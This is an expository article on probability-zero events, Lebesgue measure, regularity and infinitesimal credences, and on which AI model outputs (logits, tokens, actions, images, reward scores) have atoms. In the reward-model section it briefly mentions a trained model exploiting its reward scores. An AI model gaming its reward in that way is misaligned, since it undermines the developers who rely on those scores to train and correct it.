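# Probability zero and the sampled outputs of AI models

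## What does it mean for an outcome to have probability zero?

Probability theory gives each event a number between 0 and 1. For dice and playing cards, an event with probability zero can be treated as impossible, but when a quantity can take any value in an interval, events with probability zero can happen. If someone draws a real number uniformly at random from the interval between 0 and 1, some number comes up, even though each particular number has probability zero. Mathematicians therefore say that an event with probability one happens *almost surely*, because exceptions may exist but together have probability zero.

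Researchers who prove theorems about AI models often rely on this idea. They usually treat a model's internal quantities as real numbers, which lets them dismiss exact coincidences, such as two scores that agree to infinitely many digits, as events that almost surely do not happen. But the computers that run the models can represent only finitely many numbers, and language models (AI systems that write text) produce their output in discrete pieces, so a coincidence dismissed in a proof can occur on a real machine. How often it occurs, and whether it does any damage, depends on what is random and which values it can take.

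### Events and their probabilities

Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms of modern probability in 1933, in a book whose origins Shafer and Vovk trace in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. A probabilistic model in this tradition has three parts, which the lecture notes in MIT's *Probabilistic Models and Probability Measures* (2008) introduce one by one. The *sample space* is the set of all possible outcomes: the numbers 1 to 6 for a die, the whole interval [0,1] for the uniform draw. An *event* is a set of outcomes that receives a probability, and it occurs if the outcome lies in the set. A *probability measure* P is the rule that gives each event its number. It must never be negative, it must give the whole sample space probability 1, and it must satisfy *countable additivity*: if A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are events of which no two can occur together, then

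P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

For a die, one can define P by giving each face a weight and adding up the weights. This method fails for the uniform draw from [0,1]. If every point had the same positive weight, say one in a million, then any set of a million and one points would have a probability above 1. If every point had weight zero, there would be no contradiction, but the weights would not determine the probability of a set such as [1/2, 3/4], which should be 1/4.

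The solution is to start with intervals instead of points, and give the interval from a to b a probability equal to its length, b − a. A theorem of Constantin Carathéodory then extends this rule, in exactly one way, to every set built from intervals by countably many steps of joining sets and taking complements. MIT's *Two Fundamental Probabilistic Models* (2018) works through the construction. The result is *Lebesgue measure*, which generalises length, area and volume. A set has *measure zero* if its Lebesgue measure is 0.

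Some subsets of [0,1] are so irregular that they cannot be assigned a length without breaking the rules, so the definition covers only events rather than all subsets. The lecturer in an introductory MIT OpenCourseWare class tells students they can forget about such sets because they never come up in applications.

### From one point to all the fractions, and no further

A single point x in [0,1] lies inside an interval of length 1/10, inside one of length 1/100, and so on without end. Its probability cannot exceed any of these lengths, so it is zero.

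Every interval, however short, contains infinitely many rational numbers, or fractions. They can still be written in a list by increasing denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. Countable additivity applies to a list, so the probability that the draw lands on some fraction in the list is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, as Gnedin (2019) notes in *Measure-Theoretic Probability*. We can also cover the first fraction with an interval of length 0.0005 and each later one with an interval half as long as the one before. The intervals have total length at most 0.001, and a shorter first interval would make that total as small as we like. A uniform draw is therefore irrational almost surely.

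The same argument does not work for the whole interval, where it would prove that 1 = 0. Countable additivity covers only events that can be listed as first, second, third and so on, a restriction that the MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer calls a key subtlety. The points of [0,1] cannot be listed this way. The argument itself can be used to prove this, since any set whose points can be listed has length zero and [0,1] has length one.

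A set too large to list can still have measure zero, meaning that its total length is zero. An example from MIT is the set of numbers in [0,1] whose decimal digits are all odd. No list can include all of these numbers. Yet the numbers whose first n digits are odd fill 5ⁿ intervals of length 1/10ⁿ each, and their total length, 1/2ⁿ, shrinks to zero as n grows.

### Zero and impossible

In a finite sample space, one can more or less treat events of probability zero as impossible. In a three-point example from MIT notes, outcomes 1 and 2 each have probability one half and outcome 3 has probability 0. The event "1 or 2" then happens almost surely without being the whole sample space, and outcome 3, in the words of the notes, "has zero probability, but is still possible". Zero probability and impossibility differ here only because the sample space includes outcome 3, and removing it changes no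 probabilities. In any finite space, one can remove every outcome of probability zero. Each outcome that remains, the *support* of the distribution, has positive probability, and so does every event that contains at least one of them. "Probability zero" and "impossible" then describe the same events.

Removing every outcome with probability zero from the uniform draw would leave nothing, because each point has probability zero. We can harmlessly remove one point, or even all the fractions, but wherever we stop, zero still doesn't mean impossible in the space that remains. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer conflates the two by describing probability zero as certainty that something will not happen, but in the same class gives probability zero to the exact point where a dart lands.

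November (2019), in *Zero Probability*, finds three reasons behind the textbook claim that probability zero does not mean impossibility. The main one is that an event with probability zero can still contain an outcome in the sample space. Another is that the zero sometimes approximates an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. The third is that, on some interpretations of probability, the same event can have probability zero in one sense and positive probability in another. The mathematics here needs only the first reason, which shows that the event is possible in a fairly weak sense, since whoever built the model chose which outcomes to include in the sample space. Whether a rational person should ever assign probability zero to something they consider possible is a separate dispute, which the axioms don't settle.

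### Atoms and densities

So far, every point had probability zero because the draw was uniform. Some non-uniform draws also have this property, though it is less general than people tend to assume.

Let X be a random number and let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x. If F jumps at some value, the height of the jump is the probability that X equals that value exactly. A single value with positive probability is called an *atom*. A fair die has six atoms. The uniform draw has none, because F(x) = x on [0,1] and so F never jumps.

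Many distributions without atoms have a *density*, a function whose integral over a region gives the region's probability. The uniform density is 1 everywhere on [0,1]. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Measure Theory* gives an example with an uneven density, the square root of a uniform draw. The root is at most x exactly when the original number is at most x², so F(x) = x² and the density is 2x. The root is about nine times as likely to fall in a narrow interval around 0.9 as in an equally narrow one around 0.1, but it has probability zero of equalling either number exactly. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow interval gives approximately the interval's probability, so the density itself can exceed 1, as it does here at x = 1, where it is 2.

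The condition that matters for everything that follows is this:

**P(X = x) = 0 for every x exactly when the distribution of X has no atoms.**

If a distribution has a density, every single point has probability zero, because the integral over a point is zero. Gnedin's example, the Cantor distribution, shows that this can also happen without a density. A draw from it is a number written in base 3, with each digit set by a fair coin toss, 0 for heads and 2 for tails. Any one number requires a particular infinite run of tosses and so has probability zero. But every draw lies in the Cantor set, which is formed from [0,1] by removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After k rounds the remaining length is (2/3)ᵏ, so the set has length zero, and a uniform draw from [0,1] almost surely misses it. "Almost surely" therefore has meaning only relative to a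 specified probability measure, which is easy to forget when reading a theorem about "almost all" inputs.

It is not enough, either, that the quantity lives on a continuous scale. Toss a fair coin. On heads, set X to exactly 1/2; on tails, let X be a uniform draw from [0,1]. Then

P(X = 1/2) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½,

while every other value still has probability zero. F climbs from 0 to 1/4, leaps to 3/4 at the midpoint, and climbs again to 1. Daily rainfall behaves rather like this, with an atom at "none". Two independent draws of X agree exactly with probability 1/4, since they agree when both coins come up heads and otherwise almost never. A proof that dismissed agreement because "X is a continuous quantity" would be wrong a quarter of the time. X has no density and is not discrete, so it falls outside both of the classes that a first course usually teaches, and Rinaldo (2018), in *Advanced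 Probability Overview*, opens by telling students that some problems need more than those two.

### Numbers in a computer

In principle, you can carry out the uniform draw by tossing a fair coin forever and reading the results as the binary digits of a number. Any particular infinite sequence has probability zero, because its first n digits come up with probability 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If you stop after 24 tosses, there are 16,777,216 possible results, each with a probability of about six in a hundred million. That probability is small but positive, so each result is an atom.

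Computers always stop. Most store fractional quantities as *floating-point numbers*, which work like scientific notation in base 2. In the definition that Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, a finite floating-point number has the form

(−1)ᵇ × (s₀.s₁s₂…s_M)₂ × 2ᵉ,

where b is the sign, the binary digits s₀ to s_M are the *significand*, and e is the exponent, a whole number from a limited range. The leading digit s₀ is 1 except for zero and the very smallest numbers. The number 20.25, for instance, is 1.010001 in binary times 2⁴.

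The last digit of the significand is worth 2^−M, and the exponent scales it, so between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ neighbouring numbers lie 2^(e−M) apart. This gap is the *spacing*. It doubles each time the numbers pass a power of two. Between 16 and 32 the exponent is 4, which gives these values for three formats common in AI work:

| Format | Exponent bits | Significand digits after the point (M) | Spacing between 16 and 32 | Numbers from 16 up to, not including, 32 | Smallest positive number |
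|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 2⁻¹⁹ (about 0.0000019) | 8,388,608 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) | 1,024 | 2⁻²⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 2⁻³ (0.125) | 128 | 2⁻¹³³ |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. Bfloat16 keeps the wide range of float32 but is less precise, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 1/8.

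After each operation the computer rounds the result to the nearest number in the format. In bfloat16 both 20.26 and 20.3 become 20.25, although float16 keeps them distinct. A positive number too close to zero becomes exactly zero, which programmers call *underflow*. If a number is drawn uniformly from the interval between 16 and 32 and then rounded to bfloat16, all the real numbers within 1/16 of a stored value strictly between the two ends round to that value. They fill a length of 1/8 in an interval of length 16, so each such value has probability 1/128. Rounding therefore turns a distribution with no atoms into one made up entirely of atoms.

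Every finite floating-point number is rational, and each format has only finitely many of them, so together they have measure zero. A statement can therefore hold for almost every real number and fail for every floating-point number. "x is irrational" is a contrived example, and many useful theorems don't fail this way, but applying a result about almost all real numbers to a machine still requires further argument.

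### How a language model draws a token

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the process with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for". From the text so far the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the list. The software divides the logits by a positive number T, the *temperature*, and then applies the *softmax*, which exponentiates them and divides by the sum. With zᵢ for the logit of token i, the token's probability is

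pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Text Generation* that a temperature (T) below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens and one above 1 shifts it towards the rarer ones. If those four words were the only options and their probabilities were for T = 1, then T = 0.5 would raise "all" to 0.58 and cut "that" to 0.02, while T = 2 would cut "all" to 0.35 and raise "that" to 0.15. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually picks the token with the highest logit at that setting.

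The software then draws a token at random. In the simplest of the several schemes that real samplers use, it lays the probabilities end to end along [0,1], so that "all" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.44, "the" takes the stretch from 0.44 to 0.77, and so on. A uniform draw of 0.6 selects "the". The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model starts again from the longer text.

The uniform number had probability zero of being exactly 0.6, but the token depends only on which stretch the number falls in, and each stretch has positive length. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token in the list a positive probability, because an exponential is never zero. The next token therefore comes from a finite sample space in which every outcome has positive probability, so an event of probability zero is impossible. In floating point, however, underflow can round the smallest probabilities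 to exactly zero.

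## What follows when an outcome of probability zero is observed?

An observed outcome does not refute a hypothesis merely because the hypothesis gave it probability zero. Suppose we want to test the hypothesis that a program draws real numbers uniformly from [0,1], and its first output is some number x. Under the hypothesis, x had probability zero, but so did every other number the program could have produced. If that were enough to reject the hypothesis, we could reject it before looking at the output. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, makes the point with a fair coin tossed forever. If the coin can't land heads every time because that sequence has probability zero, then no sequence can happen, since they all have the same probability.

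Some outputs of probability zero do refute the hypothesis. An output of 1.7 would, since a uniform draw from [0,1] has no chance of landing anywhere near it. An output of exactly 1/2, taken alone, is no worse for the hypothesis than any other number in [0,1]. But suppose the only alternative is the mixed draw described earlier, in which a coin toss decides between exactly 1/2 and a uniform draw, so that 1/2 has probability one half. An output of exactly 1/2 should then make us certain that the draw was mixed, even if we had thought that a one-in-a-million possibility. How much a probability of zero counts against a hypothesis therefore depends on how probable the same outcome is under the alternatives.

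Often the alternative hypotheses also give the observed outcome probability zero, so comparing hypotheses by these probabilities means dividing zero by zero. Some philosophers want to get rid of the zeros, while statisticians keep them and compare probability densities instead.

### The case for regularity

A person's *credence* in a proposition is their degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Regularity* is the principle that a rational person gives credence zero only to what is impossible. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) discusses a version in which "impossible" means false in every possibility that the person has left open. Other readings are less plausible. If the word meant logically impossible, for example, a rational person would have to give a credence above zero to the proposition that Clinton is the number 17, as *Staying Regular?* (Hájek) points out.

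David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended regularity in 1980, and Easwaran quotes their arguments and answers them one at a time. Lewis was concerned with learning. The usual formula for the probability of A given B is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

and Bayesians, who treat probabilities as credences, hold that someone who learns B should change their credence in A to this value. They call this *conditioning* on B. If P(B) is zero, the formula divides by zero and the person has no new credence to adopt. Lewis concluded that every possible proposition must start with positive credence. Easwaran replies that the formula is only one account of conditional probability. Karl Popper took P(A given B) as basic and required only that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(A and B), which can hold when P(B) is zero. Hájek also thinks the formula is inadequate, for a very simple reason: the probability that a dart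 landed on a certain point, given that it landed on that point, is surely 1, while the formula gives 0/0.

Lewis also argued that a person who gave a possible proposition credence zero "would stubbornly refuse to believe" it whatever the evidence. Conditioning on evidence with positive probability does leave a credence of zero unchanged, but Easwaran replies that evidence which itself had probability zero can raise it. If nobody could ever obtain such evidence, perhaps because it would take an infinitely precise measurement, then the refusal is not stubborn. He adds that an infinitesimal positive credence would hardly help. Since P(A given B) is at most P(A)/P(B), an infinitesimal P(A) remains infinitesimal after any evidence B of ordinary positive probability. This is probably the most damaging of his replies, because regularity would then not achieve what Lewis wanted from it.

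Skyrms's argument was about betting. If your credence in A is zero, $0 looks like a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, but if you give the ticket away, you may lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. Easwaran answers that when two options have the same expected value, the possibility of a gain or a loss can break the tie. In Hájek's version, you choose between nothing and a ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on 1/2. Both options have an expected value of zero, but Hájek says the ticket is better. He takes this as a counterexample to the usual theory of rational choice, which ranks options by expected value alone.

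Easwaran suspects that all this rests on a simpler intuition, that someone who gives credence zero both to a dart landing on 1/2 and to a contradiction seems to be treating them as equally unlikely, when they aren't. He responds that probability theory represents propositions with sets of possibilities as well as numbers. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, while "the dart lands on 1/2" corresponds to a nonempty set. He suggests that we can count one proposition as likelier than another if it has a higher probability, or if it is true in all the same possibilities and some others. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, agrees that this ranks possible events above impossible ones but gives a counterexample to it as a general ordering.

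Ordinary probabilities cannot satisfy regularity on a continuous range, and Hájek gives a short proof. In any collection of events of which no two can occur together, at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have probability 1/3 or more, and in general at most n can have probability 1/n or more. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list all the events that have positive probability. The points of an interval are too numerous to list, so all but a listable set of them must have probability zero or be assigned no probability, however unevenly we spread the probability over the interval.

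### Infinitesimals and the coin that always lands heads

Lewis and Skyrms knew about this difficulty and proposed that credences could be infinitesimal. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson had shown how to add infinitesimals to the real numbers while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic. We start with every true statement about the real numbers that refers to numbers but not to sets of numbers. We then add the statement that a new number c is positive and, for each positive real number, the statement that c is less than it. Any finite collection of these statements can be true together, because c can be a small enough ordinary number. A theorem of logic then guarantees a number system in which all the statements are true. Mathematicians call its members *hyperreals*.

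In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that an infinite run of heads has probability zero even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. As Easwaran presents the argument, someone tosses a fair coin every second forever, and one second later someone else starts doing the same with another fair coin. Call the probability that the first coin always lands heads *a*. The probability that it lands heads on every toss after its first is 2a, because also requiring heads on the first toss halves the probability. The second coin's tosses coincide one for one with those later tosses, so its probability of always landing heads should also be 2a. But the second coin is also a fair coin tossed forever, so this probability should be a. Hence 2a = a, and subtracting a from both sides, which is as valid for infinitesimals as for ordinary numbers, gives a = 0.

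*Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) defends a theory in which every set of outcomes has a probability and only the empty set has probability zero. The theory can describe a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Standard probability theory cannot, because countable additivity would make the tickets' probabilities add up to 0 or infinity instead of 1. In the new theory, each ticket has probability 1/α, where α is an infinite number that measures the size of the set of tickets. The theory replaces countable additivity with a different rule for infinite sums and uses the sample space to construct the number system for its probabilities.

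They use this last feature to answer Williamson. "Heads on every toss after the first" has probability 2a in a model where the count starts at the first toss, and probability a in a model where it starts at the second. They say Williamson's equation mixes numbers from the two models. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*, also rejects Williamson's premise that the two runs are alike in structure.

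The theory is consistent, but it allows rotating a set to change its probability under a "uniform" draw from a circle, as another example that Benci and colleagues discuss shows. Mark a point on a circle of radius 1, move a distance of 1 around the circle, mark another point, and continue forever. The circumference is 2π, which is irrational, so no point comes up twice. Now rotate the whole set of marked points by one step. Each point moves to the next one's place, and the result is the original set without its first point. If every point has positive probability, the rotated set must be less probable than the original, although it has the same shape. Benci and colleagues explain this in the same way as the coin example, and accept that the probability of a set can depend on how it sits inside the sample space. Anyone who thinks that rotating a set should never change its probability under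 a uniform draw will prefer the ordinary theory, which gives both sets probability zero.

Easwaran's main objection came earlier and applies to hyperreal credences of any kind. He assumes that a person's credences depend on the physical facts, and that ordinary real numbers are enough to describe those facts. He also assumes that the function from the facts to the credences is simple enough for standard set theory to prove that it exists without the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. But set theory without that axiom cannot prove that any function turns real numbers into infinitesimals. So nothing about a physical person could make one infinitesimal, rather than another, their credence in the dart landing on 1/2. Easwaran grants that one could deny his premises, for instance by holding that physical quantities are themselves hyperreal.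 He also accepts infinitesimals as a calculating device. His objection is to the claim that they describe anyone's beliefs, so Benci and colleagues' theory could still be good mathematics even if he is right.

Hájek expects an arms race between the defenders of regularity and their opponents. If the defenders adopt a richer set of numbers, the opponents can propose a larger space of outcomes, such as the possible landing points of a dart thrown at the hyperreal numbers between 0 and 1. He cites a result of Alexander Pruss that, once the set of available probabilities is fixed, regularity fails for any large enough space. Benci and colleagues avoid this result by choosing the outcomes first and then building the numbers. Hájek regards that as quite a departure from Kolmogorov, whose axioms use the same numbers for every problem.

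### Comparing densities

Most statistical work needs none of this. Bayes's rule says how to compare two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, after an observation:

odds after = odds before × P(observation under H₁) / P(observation under H₂).

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*. It may be 0/0 for an exact real number, but an instrument reading has only finitely many digits. A reading of 0.90 means that the number lies between 0.895 and 0.905. Under hypothesis H₁ the number is the square root of a uniform draw, which has density 2x, and under H₂ it is a uniform draw, which has density 1. The reading has probability 0.905² − 0.895² = 0.018 under H₁ and 0.01 under H₂. The ratio is 1.8, so the reading slightly favours H₁.

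The ratio of the densities at 0.9 is also 1.8, because the probability of a narrow interval is approximately its width times the density, and the width is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels. A more precise instrument would make both probabilities smaller and leave their ratio near 1.8. Measuring in different units would multiply both densities by the same factor, which also cancels. The method requires that neither density change much within the interval. The ratio of densities is meaningful only as an approximation to the ratio of the interval's probabilities, because changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability.

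If one hypothesis has an atom at the observed value, the width no longer cancels. The mixed draw gives the reading 0.50 a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, and the uniform draw gives it 0.01, so the ratio is 50.5. With three decimals, a reading of 0.500 gives a ratio of 500.5. Each further digit that agrees with 1/2 multiplies the ratio by roughly ten. An observer with an infinitely precise instrument would become certain, but the strength of the evidence from a real instrument depends on how many digits it records.

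The choice between a density and an atom can matter in science. Easwaran mentions the exponent in a physical law, such as the 2 in an inverse-square law. A physicist whose credence over the possible exponents has a density gives probability zero to an exponent of exactly 2, and no measurement of finite precision will change that. If they think the exponent may well be exactly 2, they need to put an atom at 2 before they look at the data.

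### A great circle on a sphere

There is an obvious way to shrink an interval around a number, so doing this gives a clear answer. In two dimensions there may be several ways to shrink a region, and they can give different answers. The standard example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

Suppose a point is chosen uniformly from the surface of a sphere, so that equal areas have equal probability. You then learn that the point lies on a particular great circle, which is a circle that divides the sphere in half. The equator is one, and so is any meridian together with the meridian opposite. A great circle has no area, so this event has probability zero. How likely is the point to lie in a given part of the circle?

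One approach is to put a thin band of constant width around the circle and let the width shrink. If the circle is the equator, the band contains all points within a small latitude north or south of it. Arcs of equal length have equal areas of band around them, so the limiting distribution is uniform along the circle.

But suppose the great circle runs through the poles, and the information comes as a longitude. The natural region around a meridian is now the thin wedge between two nearby longitudes, which is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. The part of a wedge between latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ has an area proportional to sin φ₂ − sin φ₁. The part within 30 degrees of the equator therefore contains

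(sin 30° − sin(−30°)) / (sin 90° − sin(−90°)) = 1/2

of the wedge. However thin we make the wedge, the answer remains 1/2. The same arc covers 60 of the 180 degrees from pole to pole, so a band of constant width would give it only 1/3. The circle and the original distribution are the same in both calculations. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the region that we shrank.

This is easy to miss in Hájek's own question about the equator. He asks how likely the point is to lie in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, and answers "1/2, surely". Bands of constant width give 1/2. Wedges do too, wherever on the equator they narrow to a point, because a wedge has the same width at opposite points of the circle. But he notes that we can also shrink strips that are wider in the west than in the east, and these give more than 1/2. He thinks such cases show that the ratio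 formula is inadequate, since a limit of ratios is already a more complicated account. They also show that a strong intuition about one question doesn't settle other questions about the same circle.

Kolmogorov's solution was to condition on the result of an experiment instead of an isolated event. Let F be the collection of events that the experiment can settle, such as every statement about the point's longitude. For an event A, the conditional probability is then a function of the result, which Hájek writes P(A ‖ F), and it must satisfy

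∫_B P(A ‖ F) dP = P(A and B) for every B in F.

The equation requires that averaging the conditional probabilities over any range of results gives the probability that A occurs and the result falls in that range. An experiment that measures longitude gives the uneven answer along a meridian, while one that measures distance from the plane of the circle gives the uniform answer. The equation still allows a different answer at any single longitude, since one longitude adds nothing to an integral, but the continuous choice matches the shrinking wedge. Benci and colleagues quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes as saying that the result in such cases "will and must depend on which limiting operation was specified". Specifying only that the point lies on a certain circle therefore does not determine a single answer.

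### Recorded data and a repeated number

People who discuss these puzzles online sometimes object that recorded data are always discrete. If you measure lengths up to a foot with a ruler and round to the nearest sixteenth of an inch, there are only about 192 possible readings, and you can give each a positive probability. This is correct for the readings themselves, so applying Bayes's rule to them never requires dividing zero by zero as long as at least one hypothesis gives the reading a positive probability. But the objection doesn't settle the question of regularity, which also concerns unrecorded quantities, such as the exact length of the object. In practice, people also tend to calculate the probability of a reading by integrating a density, so they still rely on a continuous model.

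The objection has most force when the evidence is an exact coincidence. Suppose a random-number generator produces two numbers and a program reports only that they are equal. Consider two hypotheses about the generator. It may choose uniformly and independently from a fine grid of 2²⁴ values, which is what 24 fair coin tosses would give, or from a coarse grid of 100 values, the two-decimal numbers from 0.00 to 0.99. Whatever the first number is, the second has one chance to match it:

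| Hypothesis | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|
| Fine grid | 1/16,777,216, or about 0.00000006 |
| Coarse grid | 1/100, or 0.01 |

The likelihood ratio is 16,777,216/100, or about 168,000. If the odds for the coarse grid were 1 to 1,000 before the report, they are about 168 to 1 afterwards, a probability of about 99.4 per cent.

If we had modelled the fine grid as a continuous draw, the chance of a repeat would have been zero and the likelihood ratio infinite. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, this mistake makes little difference, because we would end up confident in the coarse grid either way. With starting odds of 1 to a billion, the continuous model would still make us certain of the coarse grid, but the correct calculation gives odds of about 1 to 6,000, so we should go on believing in the fine one.

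The calculation is for a generator that has produced only two numbers. A search for a matching pair in a longer run has to allow for all the pairs that could have matched. The calculation also assumes only two hypotheses. A third is that the generator is stuck on one value, in which case it repeats itself with probability 1, a hundred times the probability under the coarse grid. If the prior odds of a stuck generator against the fine grid were also 1 to 1,000, the match would leave a stuck generator with a probability of about 99 per cent and the coarse grid with about 1 per cent. A third draw would help, since a stuck generator would produce the same number again and a coarse grid would produce a different one 99 times out of 100.

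## Which outputs of an AI model have a continuous distribution?

Anyone who claims that an exact coincidence in a model's output has probability zero has to say what is random. It could be the prompt, the noise the software draws while it runs, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The same coincidence can have probability zero if one of these is random and a large probability if another is.

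### Countably many prompts

Suppose a trained language model has fixed weights and only the prompt is random. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 prompts of one token and ten billion of two tokens. We can list all the one-token prompts, then all the two-token prompts, and so on, reaching any given prompt after finitely many steps. The set of possible prompts is therefore countable, and so is the set of values the logits can take. This means we can't conclude that two tokens almost surely never tie just because their logits are real numbers.

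With the weights fixed, each prompt leads to exactly one vector of logits for the next token, so we can list the possible logit vectors too. By countable additivity, their probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero. The distribution of the logits therefore consists entirely of atoms. The argument does not depend on rounding. It would hold on an imaginary computer with exact arithmetic, even if every logit were irrational.

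The probability of a tie is then the total probability of the prompts that produce one. It may well be zero, but showing this requires examining the weights, because it doesn't follow from logits being real numbers. Some other coincidences have positive probability. For example, if one conversation in a thousand opens with the single word "hi", the probability that two independent conversations start with identical logit vectors is at least one in a million.

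A density can still be a good approximation. Over millions of varied prompts, a histogram of the highest logit may look smooth, and we can use a curve drawn through it to estimate how often that logit exceeds 20. But a density is no use for estimating how often two logits are equal, because it gives that event probability zero for any model.

### Where continuous randomness comes from

Logits do have a density if something continuous is random. Before training starts, developers usually draw the weights from a continuous distribution, often a Gaussian (the bell curve). In a typical language model, the logit of token i is

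zᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂ + … + wᵢ_d h_d,

where h₁ to h_d are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt and the w's are the last layer's weights for that token. Suppose the w's are independent of the h's and of each other, and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For a given prompt, zᵢ is then Gaussian with standard deviation s‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The difference between two tokens' logits is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. It equals zero with probability zero, unless every h is zero.

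For an untrained model of this kind, each prompt has probability zero of producing a tie, over the random draw of the weights. The prompts can be listed, so these probabilities add up to zero, and almost surely no prompt produces a tie. After the draw, only the prompt varies, and training then changes the weights, so a claim about the deployed model needs a further argument.

Noise is the other common source of continuous distributions. If software adds independent Gaussian noise to a logit, the sum has a density whatever the logit's original distribution. Some samplers add noise from a different distribution.

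A network can also turn a continuous distribution into one with atoms. Many networks contain *rectified linear units*, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If a unit's input is Gaussian with mean 0, its output is exactly zero half the time. The output then has a mixed distribution, like the coin toss between 1/2 and a uniform draw.

### Actions, images and scores

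A robot controller chooses its actions by a rule called a *policy*. In a Gaussian policy, the network computes the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the software draws the action from it. Motors have limits, so the software often clips the action to a range such as −1 to 1. With mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the draw exceeds 1 with probability 0.16 and falls below −1 with probability 0.001. The clipped action therefore has an atom of 0.16 at 1 and a much smaller one at −1, with a density in between. If training raises the mean to 1.5, the atom at 1 grows to 0.84, and the robot applies exactly the maximum force most of the time.

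A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from Gaussian noise and removing it in steps. In exact arithmetic, the distribution of the resulting images has no atoms, provided that no step sends a whole region of possible values to a single image. It may still lack a density. Many image generators run the process on a compressed version of the image, which has fewer numbers, and then expand it. A smooth expansion can reach only a set of measure zero among all possible images. The distribution of the outputs then has neither atoms nor a density, like the Cantor distribution.

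When saving the image, the software usually rounds each colour value to an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 such values, so the number of possible images has about 473,000 digits. After rounding, every image that the generator can produce is an atom. For a detailed picture, the atom's probability is so small that nobody should expect to get the same file twice. For a single pixel, it can be large, particularly at 0 and 255, because clipping sets values below the range to 0 and values above it to 255.

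The size of the atoms also matters for *reward models*, which score a model's responses for use in training. Some reward models compute the score as a single number from the final layer. By the countable-prompts argument, this score has atoms, but two different responses need not get the same score. Others generate the score as text. If the permitted scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, any eleven responses include at least two with the same score. Developers may accept these ties for other reasons. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) cites studies in which written scores were more robust than scores from a single number or a histogram, and harder for the model being trained to exploit.

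The table assumes exact arithmetic, except where the software deliberately clips or rounds.

| Output | What is random | Atoms? |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of a trained model | The prompt | Yes, and nothing else |
| Logits for one prompt, before training | Gaussian weights | No, unless every h is zero |
| Logits with Gaussian noise added | The noise | No |
| Reward score computed as a single number | The prompt and response | Yes, often one per response |
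| Reward score written as text | The sampled tokens | Yes, shared by many responses |
| Sampled token | The sampler's uniform draw | Yes, one per possible token |
| Gaussian action before clipping | The policy's noise | No |
| Gaussian action after clipping | The policy's noise | Yes, at the two limits |
| Diffusion image before rounding | The starting noise and any added later | No, unless a step collapses a region |
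| Diffusion image after rounding to 8 bits | The same noise | Yes, and nothing else |
| Number written as text | The sampled tokens | Yes, and nothing else |

### The probability of writing 0.7

The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because a forecast or a confidence level looks like a real number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks a language model for the probability of rain tomorrow, and the model's tokens for numbers are single digits and the decimal point. To answer "0.7" it must write "0", then the point, then "7", and then stop. Let these have probabilities 0.98, 0.99, 0.30 and 0.60, each given the tokens before it. The answer "0.7" then has probability

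0.98 × 0.99 × 0.30 × 0.60 ≈ 0.17.

A real-valued forecast with a density would equal 0.7 with probability zero, while this one does so about once in six attempts.

Without the last factor, the product would be the probability that the answer *begins* with 0.7, which includes answers such as 0.72 and 0.75. Different texts can also have the same value, as "0.7" and "0.70" do. After the 7, the model writes another digit with probability 0.40. If that digit is 0 a tenth of the time and the model then always stops, the answer "0.70" has a probability of about 0.01, and the value 0.7 has a total probability of about 0.19.

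Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, applied this method to whole numbers. For each number, he multiplied the token probabilities together and by the probability of stopping, then added the results for the versions with and without a leading space. He points out that without the stopping factor, "1" and "17" would not be separate events, since every 17 begins with a 1. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, chose a slightly different event, the number's digits followed by anything other than a digit, so an answer of 17.5 counts towards 17.

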